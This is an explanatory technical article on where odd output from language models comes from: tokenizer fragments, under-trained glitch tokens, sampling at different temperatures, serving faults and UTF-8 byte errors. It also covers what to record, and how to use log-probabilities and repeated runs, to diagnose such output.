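# Invented words, stray characters and sudden changes of language or register in language model output: how to find the cause

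## How a model chooses each token, and where an odd one can enter

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in everything written so far, adds one small piece, and repeats this with the lengthened text until the answer is complete. Almost all of its output is real words in the right language, but occasionally it produces a word that exists in no language, a Chinese character inside an English sentence, or a line of Russian that nobody asked for. It may also change *register*, the variety of a language that suits a setting, as when a formal letter slips into slang for half a sentence.

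*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) contains an early example of odd output. Its English-to-German system translated "asinine situation" as "Asinin-Situation", while the human translation was "dumme Situation" (stupid situation).

An *invented word*, as the term is used here, is a string that the model uses as a word although no language has it and nobody asked for a new one. This excludes new words that the user requested, such as names for a detergent. False statements are also a separate subject, since a sentence that gives the wrong year for a treaty can be made up entirely of ordinary words, and inspecting the wording won't reveal the error. Dictionaries are only a crude test for invented words, because they omit many valid ones. Sennrich and colleagues looked at 100 rare words in their German training text and counted 56 compounds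 and 21 names, most of them presumably good German that dictionaries don't list.

Different faults can produce the same odd text, so finding the cause requires knowing how it got there. It can enter at five points: the vocabulary, the model's learned probabilities, the sampling rule, the serving system, and the conversion of tokens back to text.

### Cutting the text into tokens

Suppose a user types "The dog chased the" and leaves the model to continue (the example is adapted from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). A separate program, the *tokenizer*, first cuts the text into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or even parts of characters. It then looks up each token's number in a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. The model can read and emit only tokens on that list. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)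 gives the vocabulary size of these two models, which anyone may download and run, as 201,088 tokens.

Engineers usually build the list by *byte-pair encoding*, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data and Sennrich and colleagues adapted to words. The procedure starts from single characters, plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps for a number of rounds the engineer chooses. On a toy text of four words (low, lowest, newer, wider), the early merges join "r" to the end mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the final "r". The tokenizer can then write "lower", which does not occur in that text, as "low" and "er".

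The German training text contained 100 million words, with 1.75 million distinct forms. After 59,500 merges, about 63,000 distinct tokens covered the text, and its length had grown only to 112 million tokens. Splitting it into single characters would have produced 550 million.

But pieces that can build "lower" can also build strings that are not words. Sennrich and colleagues wanted a system that could "productively generate new words". When their two byte-pair systems wrote German words that had never occurred in the training text, 32.4% and 38.6% of those words matched the human translation. The rest were not all mistakes, since the translator may have chosen a synonym, but they included the invented word "Asinin". The pieces also need not match the meaningful parts of a word. One system built the German for "research institutes" from "forsch", "ungsinstitu" and "ten", although "ungsinstitu"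 is not a meaningful unit in German.

Odd tokens can come from the vocabulary itself. Besides fragments like "ungsinstitu", it may contain *incomplete tokens*, which hold only some of the bytes of a character, and *under-trained tokens*, which appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that under-trained tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on less text.

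### From scores to probabilities

The model proper turns the tokens of "The dog chased the" into a long row of numbers, a vector $h$, that summarises the context. For every entry $i$ in the vocabulary it also holds a vector $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, both fixed once training ends. The raw score of that entry, its *logit*, is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i .$$

The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Every entry gets one at every step, the junk fragments included. A formula known as softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

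$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, a number that the operator sets. Dividing the logits by a large $T$ shrinks the differences between them, which makes unlikely tokens more likely.

Shrink the vocabulary to four candidates for the next token: "cat", "ball", "car" and the stray German "ungsinstitu". Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the same numbers will serve for the dog. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125. The probability of "cat" is therefore 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637, and the fragment gets 0.368 / 19.125, or 0.019. Other temperatures give other splits from the same logits:

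| Temperature | cat | ball | car | ungsinstitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A well-trained model would give the fragment a far lower probability than this in an English sentence about a dog. But softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and in a real vocabulary about 200,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining probability.

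An odd token can also come from the learned probabilities themselves, without an unlucky draw during sampling. If training has left the model with a high logit for an odd token in some context, the model will normally write that token there, at any temperature.

### Drawing one token and feeding it back

Under *greedy decoding*, which many interfaces offer as "temperature zero", the program always takes the most likely token, here "cat". Most chat services sample instead. Hydari and Iqbal describe sampling as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1, on which each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. With the figures for $T = 1$, "cat" covers the line up to 0.637, "ball" from there to 0.839, "car" to 0.981, and the fragment "ungsinstitu" the rest. The computer generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.40 gives "cat" and 0.99 gives "ungsinstitu".

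An odd token can therefore enter through the sampling rule, so operators use *truncation*, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw. This matters because a long answer takes many draws. If each token has a one in ten thousand chance of being odd, an answer of a thousand tokens will contain at least one odd token nearly one time in ten.

The program then appends the chosen token to the context, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. This loop explains why odd tokens often come in clusters. After an unlucky draw, the model has to continue "The dog chased the" plus "ungsinstitu". In the German text it learned from, that fragment has only a few usual continuations, so "ten" is now probably a strong candidate. After that, a German verb may well be more likely than an English one. In ordinary generation the model can't delete the stray token, which stays in the context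 for every later step. The tokens that follow need not be accidents, since each can be a likely continuation of the text before it. An investigator who finds a paragraph of stray German should therefore examine its first token most closely.

An odd token does not always derail the output. The English words before it still affect every later score, and the model may go straight back to English. Output can also derail without an unlucky draw, because the context includes text besides the user's message, such as the operator's instructions, documents fetched by a search and results from other programs. An odd string in any of these affects later tokens in the same way.

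### Control tokens, and how an answer ends

*Control tokens*, which readers are not meant to see, mark where a message begins and ends, who is speaking, or where the model calls another program (a *tool call*). Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and the software to run them, explains in its *Chat templates* documentation that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Only the control tokens separate the user's messages from the assistant's. In OpenAI's format, they also sort the model's output into separate channels for the *reasoning text* it writes before its answer, calls to outside functions, and the answer itself.

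A model signals the end of its answer with a stop token. The program that runs the loop does not check whether the reply is complete. It requests another token until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a maximum length, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains. The stop token has a logit like any other token, so a different token can be chosen instead. When that happens after the last useful sentence, the model continues with filler.

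*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of how models learn to reason, shows weaker models reaching a correct answer and then continuing to write aimlessly until they exceed the length limit. In models that describe images, *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) attributes part of the same problem to training on long captions, which makes the end token less likely. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used prompts assembled artificially from tokens to provoke over-long output in all twelve models they tested, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn against taking their rates as the frequency in ordinary use, where such output is rare.

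Sometimes the model does emit the end-of-turn token, but the software ignores it. In *Not stopping after first generation*, a thread on the page of one of Meta's Llama models, the user Techinix posted an answer that came out in the desired format and then continued. The extra text included an apology for a mistake, the model's thanks to itself for the correction, a statement that it was waiting, and eventually "Bye for now!", with an end-of-turn token after nearly every line. Another user had fixed the same problem by telling the program which tokens should end the answer. A different mistake is to leave out the token that opens the assistant's reply. According to Hugging Face, the model may then continue writing the user's message. Either mistake can look like an unexplained change of voice to a reader who sees only the text.

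### On the server and back into text

This arithmetic runs on a *serving system*, the hardware and software that execute the trained model and return its output. The serving system can alter the result even when the model and settings stay the same. Providers process several users' requests in one batch, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the batch size can change how the machine groups its additions, which affects rounding and therefore the logits. These shifts are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can make even greedy decoding choose a different one, and everything after it can then differ. Faults in the hardware or software can cause more serious errors.

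The tokenizer then turns the tokens back into text by looking up the string for each one and joining the strings end to end. It adds no spaces, since many current tokenizers store the space inside the token, so the entry for "cat" is really a space followed by "cat". A fragment from the middle of a word has no such space. If the model happened to draw the fragment "ungsinstitu" after "the", and then "ten", the output reads "The dog chased theungsinstituten". The invented word consists entirely of valid vocabulary entries, and the tokenizer joined them correctly.

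Errors can also occur when software joins the tokens into text. It may show an incomplete character as a replacement symbol, or let a control token through as plain text. A user on Nvidia's developer forum reported the second fault with gpt-oss-120b, whose visible answer contained the literal marker that the model produces when it has finished. The model was supposed to produce that token, but the software should not have displayed it.

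### Three readings of an odd word

People tend to explain such output in one of three ways. The first is a *tokenisation artefact*, in which the model has produced one of the fragments or badly learned entries in its vocabulary. If so, the problem should be tied to particular strings and return whenever they do. The second is *decoding noise*, in which sampling happened to pick an unlikely token. A second run should then usually come out clean, and a lower temperature should make such accidents rarer, though a fault in the serving system can look much the same from outside. The third is a *meaningful deviation*, in which the string carries some sense or serves some purpose for the model that the expected word would not have. A high learned probability is not enough to establish this, because training can leave a model with a strong habit that serves no purpose, and even a word that recurs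 a thousand times may be such a habit.

The readings can be compatible, because they answer partly different questions: what made the string possible, why it appeared on this occasion, and whether it carries meaning. Byte-pair encoding made "Asinin-Situation" possible, since Sennrich and colleagues' system spelled it from the pieces "As", "in", "in-" and "Situation". Random choice played no part, because the system used beam search, which carries forward the best-scoring partial translations. The word also carries meaning. Sennrich and colleagues judged it wrong but plausible as a loanword, and a German reader with some English could probably work out what was meant. If the same network had sampled its output, chance might have decided on each run whether the reader saw "Asinin" or "dumme", and all three readings would then be true of the same word.

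## Recording the odd output and saying what kind it is

An investigator can test all three readings, but only with a good record of the run and a clear description of what went wrong. The description comes first because a broken character and a sudden line of Russian require different tests.

### Kinds of odd output

The smallest faults affect a single word. A non-word built from parts of real words looks pronounceable and half familiar. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to spell "hierarchy" with hyphens between the letters. It spelled out "hypherarchy", apparently a cross between the word and the "hyphens" of the request. Two similar faults contain only real words, so they don't count as invented words here. The first is a missing space that fuses two words. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers,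 messages between the model's agents may contain spacing errors. The second is an invented label that combines real words in a new way, such as "exact-head checks", and the guide suggests telling the model to avoid these.

A broken character shows up as a replacement symbol or an empty box. An altered character has the wrong accent, comes from another alphabet or has extra marks around it, and is easier to miss because the word stays readable. A contributor to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 online discussion of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, posted output containing ".h.i.n.k. .a.b.o.u.t. .t.h.i.s", with a full stop before every letter.

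Sometimes the odd string is in the user's message, and the model answers as if the message said something else. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it returned "Distribute". Adding a space within the string can be enough to fix this. In an example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, but correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library.

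Foreign material can replace part of a word, appear between words or take over the text. When Li and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model from Meta to spell "marzo" (March in Italian and Spanish), it wrote "m-a-r-c-h-o", which contains the English month. Stray material can also be whole words. The website AI Productivity lists Arabic insertions among ChatGPT's defects of 2026, and Chinese gambling phrases turned up in its answers the same year. The original language resumes immediately after a stray word, whereas a lasting change of language continues through the sentences that follow. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), the blog Austin's Nerdy Things describes sending the model two hash marks and getting, among other things, pieces of documents in Portuguese and Russian.

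A change of register usually leaves the grammar intact, but the text suits a different reader or a different kind of document. When the same blogger sent the opening lines of a web page's source file, Claude continued the file, began a poem and then wrote itself a note in a hidden comment: "is this about the house or about me? keep going?" Leaked control text is easier to recognise, because a tag or channel name appears in the answer. One of the blogger's runs opened with the tag that marks the start of the model's private reasoning. About 1% of the collected responses contained such a leak.

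In a loop, the model repeats a word or phrase many times for no purpose. In the forum thread *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported about 1,000 tokens of "are" in the reasoning text of Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor's staff called it a known issue. Word salad has no such regular pattern, and though its words may be real, they don't form coherent sentences.

An ordinary word used far too often looks normal in any single answer, so the overuse shows only when the word is counted across many answers. In 160 of Claude Opus 5's early responses to nearly empty messages, 8.75% of first lines contained "cartograph", as in "cartographer". The odd vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 model is another example of this kind.

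### Glitch tokens, and what their symptoms reveal

A *glitch token* makes a model behave erratically when it appears in the input, usually because it is under-trained. Li and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of glitch tokens in 2024, covering seven models and the 182,517 entries of three tokenizers. At temperature zero, they asked the models to repeat each string, spell it with hyphens, and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any one of these tasks, and collected 7,895.

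They sorted the tokens by appearance into run-together words ("ByPrimaryKey"), meaningless strings of letters ("davidjl"), strings of punctuation, mixtures of letters and symbols, and strings with non-ASCII characters ("réalis"). They also sorted the models' failures into small misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. The type of failure depended heavily on the task. Misspellings made up 2% of GPT-3.5's failures at repeating and 47% of its failures at spelling, so the form of a bad answer is a poor guide to which token caused it.

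The definition is also very broad. It includes ordinary strings such as "hierarchy" and "doesn", and on average between 2% and 3.4% of the tokens in three common chat datasets counted as glitch tokens. Counting characters is hard for a model that reads whole tokens, so failing at it need not mean that training neglected the token. Failing to repeat a string is better evidence of that. Tang and colleagues ran similar tests on ten models, several of them from 2026, and found that 11.86% to 19.50% of vocabulary entries failed at least one, so the same caution applies to their figures.

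A list of glitch tokens for one model doesn't transfer well to another, even when the two share a tokenizer. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had only a third of their glitch tokens in common. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models and 15,878 in the larger. An investigator therefore needs to know exactly which model ran, and should search the whole input, including any code or retrieved documents, for that model's glitch tokens.

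### The record to keep

Many reports consist of a screenshot, which loses most of the information needed to test the fault later. Every character matters, in the input as well as the output. Austin's Nerdy Things measured an average of 1,326 tokens in Claude Opus 5's responses to a message of three hyphens, but the model answered two hyphens with a short remark that the message looked empty. One reader of *Opus 5 Glitch Text* could not reproduce the fault until somebody explained which dash to type, and the right and wrong dashes look the same on the page. Saving the raw response to a file preserves such differences.

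The record should include the token identifiers (the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary), because different sequences of tokens can produce identical text. For example, "infrastructure" is normally one token for Qwen3.8, a Chinese open model, but it became three when Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rule for the fragment "rastructure". The record should also include each token's log-probability (the natural logarithm of its probability), its rank (1 is the most likely token) and a few of the alternatives.

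The rest of the record describes the circumstances:

- **Model version and settings.** Settings include the temperature, any truncation, the operator's instructions and any required output format. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a user traced an endless "end.end.end" to a required format. On Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5 answered three hyphens with a whole document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls without operator instructions, and in none of 24 once a short instruction described a chat with a user.
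- **Time.** Providers repair and replace systems without notice. The author of *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking* saw that loop within an hour of the model's release on Nvidia's service.
- **Context length and request number.** In *Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation*, staff used the request number to confirm that their servers had worked normally. They blamed the loop on a conversation of 33 messages.
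- **Tool calls.** GPT-6 models can go on writing while a tool runs and can accept new instructions halfway through a task, so fresh text may enter the context between two sentences of an answer.

How much of this an outsider can get in 2026 depends on who runs the model. People who run an open model on their own can get nearly all of it. vLLM, a program for serving models, returns the text, the token identifiers and the reason generation stopped. It can also return the log-probability, rank and decoded text of each token at every position.

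Commercial interfaces offer less. OpenAI's log-probability record includes each token's text, bytes, log-probability and leading alternatives, but not its identifier or rank. Developers can request the record only with reasoning switched off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no log-probabilities. Requests can fail even on models that support the option. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got server errors from several models when they requested two or more alternatives, and *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports an empty list whenever the request specified the output format.

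Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. About a year later the developer J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that they are "no longer returned for 3.X models", and that this is intended. For such models the only substitute is to repeat the request many times and count how often each output appears.

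### Reading log-probability and rank

Suppose an English answer contains a stray German word, and the investigator has the log-probability of its first token. Raising $e$ to that number gives back the probability:

$$e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74 \qquad\qquad e^{-9.2} \approx 0.0001$$

A log probability of −0.3 means the token had a 74% chance, so it must have ranked first, because all the other tokens shared the remaining 26%. The model's scores strongly favoured the German word, and most repeats from the same context should contain it. A log probability of −9.2 means the chance was about 0.01%, so either the draw was rare or a fault in the system running the model supplied the token. These interpretations apply only to the first odd token, because it may have made the later ones more likely.

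A token's rank helps interpret a probability that is neither high nor low. A token with a 10% chance may be the most likely one at the opening of a story, where hundreds of words would fit, or it may come second to a word with an 88% chance. Rank can also show that a token could not have been drawn under the recorded settings. If the settings allowed only the 50 most likely tokens and the chosen one has rank 400, either the software did not apply the settings or the record is wrong.

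The investigator also has to know at what stage the software took the log probabilities, because later processing can make a word that looks almost impossible in the record merely uncommon. In vLLM's V1 version, they come from the model's raw output, before any later processing, according to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on its forum. Suppose the expected English word had a log probability of −0.3 and the German one had −9.2 at the same position. The raw figures make the English word about 7,300 times as likely. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the log probabilities, so the English word is then only about 86 times as likely.

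A log probability of −0.3 could come from a habit left by training, a retrieved document containing the same German word, or a hardware fault that corrupted the scores before the software turned them into probabilities. It is also no evidence that the word carries meaning. A value of −9.2 could reflect bad luck or faulty sampling software. With an open model, the investigator can run the saved tokens through the model on a second machine and compare the scores. A large difference would suggest a problem with the first machine. A closed model's reported values may be incomplete. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claimed, without confirmation from OpenAI, that the company's figures hide special tokens and mask tokens drawn from below the top 20.

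### Why one report is weak evidence

In early October 2026 a story spread through Russian social media that a single word could break ChatGPT. A user of X wrote that she had asked ChatGPT for a Serbian translation of a sentence containing "полупозвонок", a medical term for a malformed vertebra, and that it "hissed" at her for three screens. The journalist German Vologzhanin tried the word on his own phone and got a normal translation, as he reported in *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* ("They found a word that breaks ChatGPT on Android", androidinsider.ru, 2026).

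Vologzhanin offered glitch tokens as a possible explanation. A rare medical term is unlikely to have a vocabulary entry of its own, though one of its pieces could be under-trained. Glitch tokens tend to produce long answers, averaging 199 tokens against 59 for normal ones in tests by Li and colleagues, but so do loops with other causes. Vologzhanin also pointed out that answers vary from run to run, users may have different versions of the model, and OpenAI could already have fixed the fault. One could test the explanation by sending the same sentence many times with the suspect word and many times with "позвонок", the ordinary word for a vertebra. If both versions fail equally often, the suspect word is not the cause.

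One clean attempt settles very little. If a fault strikes a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it, an investigator needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. That comes to 29 runs for a fault that strikes one time in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. Vologzhanin's single success excludes, at the same level of confidence, only a fault that strikes more than 95% of the time. Measuring the rate, or showing that a new setting lowers it, takes many more runs than catching the fault once.

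The runs also have to be made under the same conditions. One contributor to *Opus 5 Glitch Text* failed to reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's website in more than 30 attempts, while another saw it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 30 failures in a row would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trillion tries, so the two contributors cannot have been testing the same thing. The first contributor reproduced the behaviour after switching to the developer interface, and a third, who compared accounts, concluded that some could not show it at all.

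Posted examples are also a biased sample. If people make a million translation requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault will produce about one new screenshot a day, and nobody posts the normal outputs. In the Opus 5 discussion, a commenter noticed that the posted outputs often dealt with mental illness and flattery, and inferred that they came from safety training. Another replied that people share such material more readily than recipes. The original poster had chosen the most shocking examples, and a second contributor labelled a batch "not representative". The commenter's own runs were nearly all on those themes, but nearly all of them used the same prompt wording.

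The blog Austin's Nerdy Things reports 649 calls through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's own, with Claude running the tests. Ten identical messages of three hyphens produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens, so any single reply would have given a false idea of the fault. Some replies began in the middle of a word, which looked like hidden formatting text leaking from the server. To test this, the blogger sent a message that ended in "layout: post". The replies opened with "_id", "_title" and "_categories", which turned "post" into field names such as "post_id". A leak would not have depended on the last word typed, so the blogger dropped that explanation.

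The visible sign can therefore supply only a first suspect, and the quickest check may clear it.

| Visible sign | First suspect | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-word built from real parts | An unlikely draw in mid-word | Log-probability of its first odd piece |
| Replacement symbol, box or altered letter | An incomplete token, or software that joins bytes wrongly | Raw bytes of the output |
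| Word the model cannot repeat | An under-trained token in the input | The same request with a space inside the word |
| One foreign word, after which the original language resumes | An unlikely draw, or a learned preference if it recurs | Log-probability, or repeated runs |
| Lasting change of language | A learned preference, or foreign text in the context | Language of everything in the context |
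| Sudden slang, markup or private notes | Confusion over where the user's message ends | Chat format and operator's instructions |
| Leaked control text | Software that separates the answer from the rest | Token identifiers |
| Loop | Repetition already in the context, or a required output format | A new chat without the format |
| Word salad for many users at once | The serving system | Time of the fault and other users' reports |
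| Ordinary word used far too often | A habit from training | A count across many unrelated answers |

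## Checking the tokenizer: assembled non-words, broken characters and tokens the model never learned

The tokenizer is a natural thing to check first, because it splits a given text the same way every time, and an investigator can examine an open model's tokenizer without running the model.

### Why non-words are always within reach

Many current tokenizers build their vocabulary from the 256 possible bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* that these are enough to write all 154,998 characters in version 16 of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Such a tokenizer can therefore encode any text, but it also lets the model write any non-word, and only the probabilities the model has learned make it favour real words. The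 vocabulary of gpt-oss, for example, has 201,088 entries, which can form about 40 billion different pairs, while a large English dictionary lists perhaps half a million words.

It is unclear how often models produce assembled non-words in ordinary use. Iwamoto and Kanayama (2024), in *LLM Neologism*, searched 3,187 Japanese responses for altered words, but recorded only whether a model had produced any. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, counted recognisable words, but in a stress test. Neither paper gives a rate for ordinary output or covers Finnish or Turkish, where a rate would be most useful. Those languages build long words out of many endings, so a model has more joins to get wrong, and dictionary checks work worst in them.

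The stress test does show one way to make a model write non-words. Zheng and colleagues split ordinary English prompts into single characters before passing them to the model. The letters were unchanged, but the model had not been trained on such sequences of tokens. Base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, produced phrases like "haviin gauests at your hoome". At most 31.7% of their words were among the 10,000 most common in English.

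The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could still recognise the words, repeating 90.8% of them correctly. But when Zheng and colleagues showed it a real misspelling next to a correct word cut in the unusual way, it picked out the misspelling only 48.2% of the time, no better than guessing. They suggest that the model treats the unusual cuts as bad spelling and continues in the same style. The instruction-trained version was nearly as poor at telling the two apart (55.8%), yet it answered in good English. It had learned to write a reply, which did not have to copy the style of the question.

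When Zheng and colleagues repeated the instruction training on a small Llama model without the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, the share of common words fell from 78.6% to 7.0%. If a base model, or a chat model with a faulty chat format, produces misspelled output, it therefore makes sense to check the token identifiers of the *input*. If the software has split the prompt in a way the tokenizer never would, that may be the whole explanation.

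### One wrong byte

Broken and altered characters come from a level below the word. UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The opening bits of the first byte give the length of the character, and every later byte begins with the bits 10. The remaining bits, joined together, form the character's Unicode number. Programmers write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, so 東 ("east") is E6 9D B1:

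| Byte | Bits | Role | Bits left for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| E6 | 1110 0110 | Opens a three-byte character | 0110 |
| 9D | 1001 1101 | Continues it | 011101 |
| B1 | 1011 0001 | Completes it | 110001 |

The bits in the last column join to form 0110 0111 0111 0001, or 6771 in hexadecimal, which is the number for 東. If the third byte is B0 instead of B1, the number becomes 6770, and the reader sees 杰, a character common in Chinese given names. The software can't detect this mistake, because each of the 64 possible continuation bytes completes a real Chinese character after E6 9D. If the third byte is missing, the software can't complete the character and shows a replacement symbol. A wrong character and a replacement symbol can therefore both come from an error in a single byte.

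A model can make this mistake only with characters that its tokenizer splits into several tokens. For some models, that includes most kanji (the Chinese characters used in Japanese) and most Korean syllable blocks. Iwamoto and Kanayama counted 549 whole kanji in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and 701 in that of Llama 2, while Japan's official list for everyday use has 2,136. The same two vocabularies contain 129 and 111 of the 11,172 possible Korean syllable blocks.

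Their account of how an altered character arises runs as follows. Suppose a Llama-style model is writing 保険 ("insurance"). It has produced 保 and the first two bytes of 険, and needs BA to finish. The word 保証 ("guarantee") also starts with 保, turns up in similar sentences, and ends in the byte BC. At this point BC may get a higher probability than BA, and the two words run together:

| Text | Bytes of the second character | Meaning |
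|---|---|---|
| 保険 | E9 99 BA | insurance |
| 保証 | E8 A8 BC | guarantee |
| 保陼 | E9 99 BC | none |

Iwamoto and Kanayama call this *LLM neologism*. One of their examples from the web is 勤勠, whose second character combines the bytes E5 8B from 勤務 ("work") with A0 from 勤怠 ("work attendance"). They also found examples in Chinese and Korean. In all of them, the damaged character was the second in a two-character word, as one would expect if the two words compete because they share their first character.

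The mechanism is plausible, but there is little quantitative evidence for it. Iwamoto and Kanayama listed possible mixtures in advance and searched the web for them, so it is unsurprising that each find could be traced to two parent words. For the 3,187 responses, they asked models to describe Wikipedia topics whose titles contained a parent word, which should make the fault more likely than in normal use. Elyza, a Japanese model with Llama 2's 701 kanji, produced an altered word, while Granite and Swallow, whose vocabularies hold 5,663 and 2,835 kanji, did not. This is consistent with a fuller vocabulary protecting against the fault, but the fault is so rare that finding none proves little, as they acknowledge.

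Checking a single suspicious character takes a minute. The investigator writes out its bytes, then looks for two words that fit the sentence, one that shares the opening bytes and another that supplies the last byte. If both exist, the tokenizer almost certainly made the character possible. The log-probability of the token containing the last byte will usually show whether sampling picked the wrong byte by chance or the model gave it a high probability.

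### Pairs of incomplete tokens

The same split characters can also cause problems in the input. Jang and colleagues counted between 1,222 and 2,956 incomplete tokens in the vocabulary of each of five models released in 2024. Such a token can appear only beside another that completes its character, so it occurs in few combinations in the training data. Its stray bytes may also belong to several unrelated characters, and only the neighbouring token determines which. Jang and colleagues therefore suspected that models would process incomplete tokens poorly in unfamiliar pairings.

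To test this, they built what they call *improbable bigrams*, pairs of incomplete tokens that together form valid text but combine scripts in ways that rarely occur in training data. One example is サーミ能, three Japanese katakana characters followed by a kanji. The tokenizer splits the third character, ミ (bytes E3 83 9F), between two tokens. The first contains サー and the bytes E3 83, and the second contains the byte 9F and 能.

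They asked each model to repeat up to 100 such strings, using four different prompts and greedy decoding, and counted a string as a failure only if the model got it wrong under all four. All the tokens came from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, so undertraining was not the obvious explanation. For comparison, they used pairs of whole tokens with about the same amount of training. As a control, they also split the same strings at character boundaries, so that サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能.

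| Model | Failures, incomplete pairs | Failures, whole-token pairs | Failures, same strings cut at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The control gives a very clear result for Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo. The characters stay the same, and the model has to remember more tokens, in a split the tokenizer never produces, yet the problem nearly disappears. Qwen2.5 improves by about two thirds, but Exaone still fails on half of the strings, and Command-R gets slightly worse. Jang and colleagues wondered whether Command-R's very large vocabulary was responsible but didn't settle the question. Re-cutting the text is therefore a useful test, but a failure to improve doesn't rule out the tokenizer as the cause.

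These strings are also deliberately unnatural. People rarely type half a Japanese word followed by an unrelated character, though someone might do so to create a username that an automated moderator can't copy correctly. The experiment shows that well-trained incomplete tokens can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do in normal text.

### How a string enters the vocabulary and disappears from training

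Under-trained tokens are a different problem, since their characters may be ordinary. Land and Bartolo could trace some of them to their source because the developers of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, published the text they used to build its tokenizer. One document showed how long a Java variable name can be by repeating a very long name made of Latin filler text. Byte-pair encoding counts frequent neighbours regardless of how many documents they come from, so this file alone added several long, useless entries to the vocabulary. A file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, contributed "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German name for a dialect.

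Such a string stays in the vocabulary even if the developers then train the model on other text, or on a cleaned version without the file. Fragments of longer tokens also stay. To build the GPT-2 token for the username "TheNitromeFan", the procedure first had to create "TheNitrome". The tokenizer then uses the longer token whenever the username appears, so the shorter one almost never appears in the model's training data.

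Reusing another model's tokenizer leaves more tokens under-trained. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text collection as its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data.

What neglect does to a token follows from the way training works. The model holds two vectors for each entry. It looks up the input vector when the token appears in the text, and it uses the output vector $w_i$ to compute the token's logit. At each training step, the output vector changes in proportion to

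$$-(p_i - y_i)\,h ,$$

where $h$ summarises the context as before, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave the token, and $y_i$ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, $y_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes $w_i$ a little further away from the current context. After billions of steps its logit is very low nearly everywhere.

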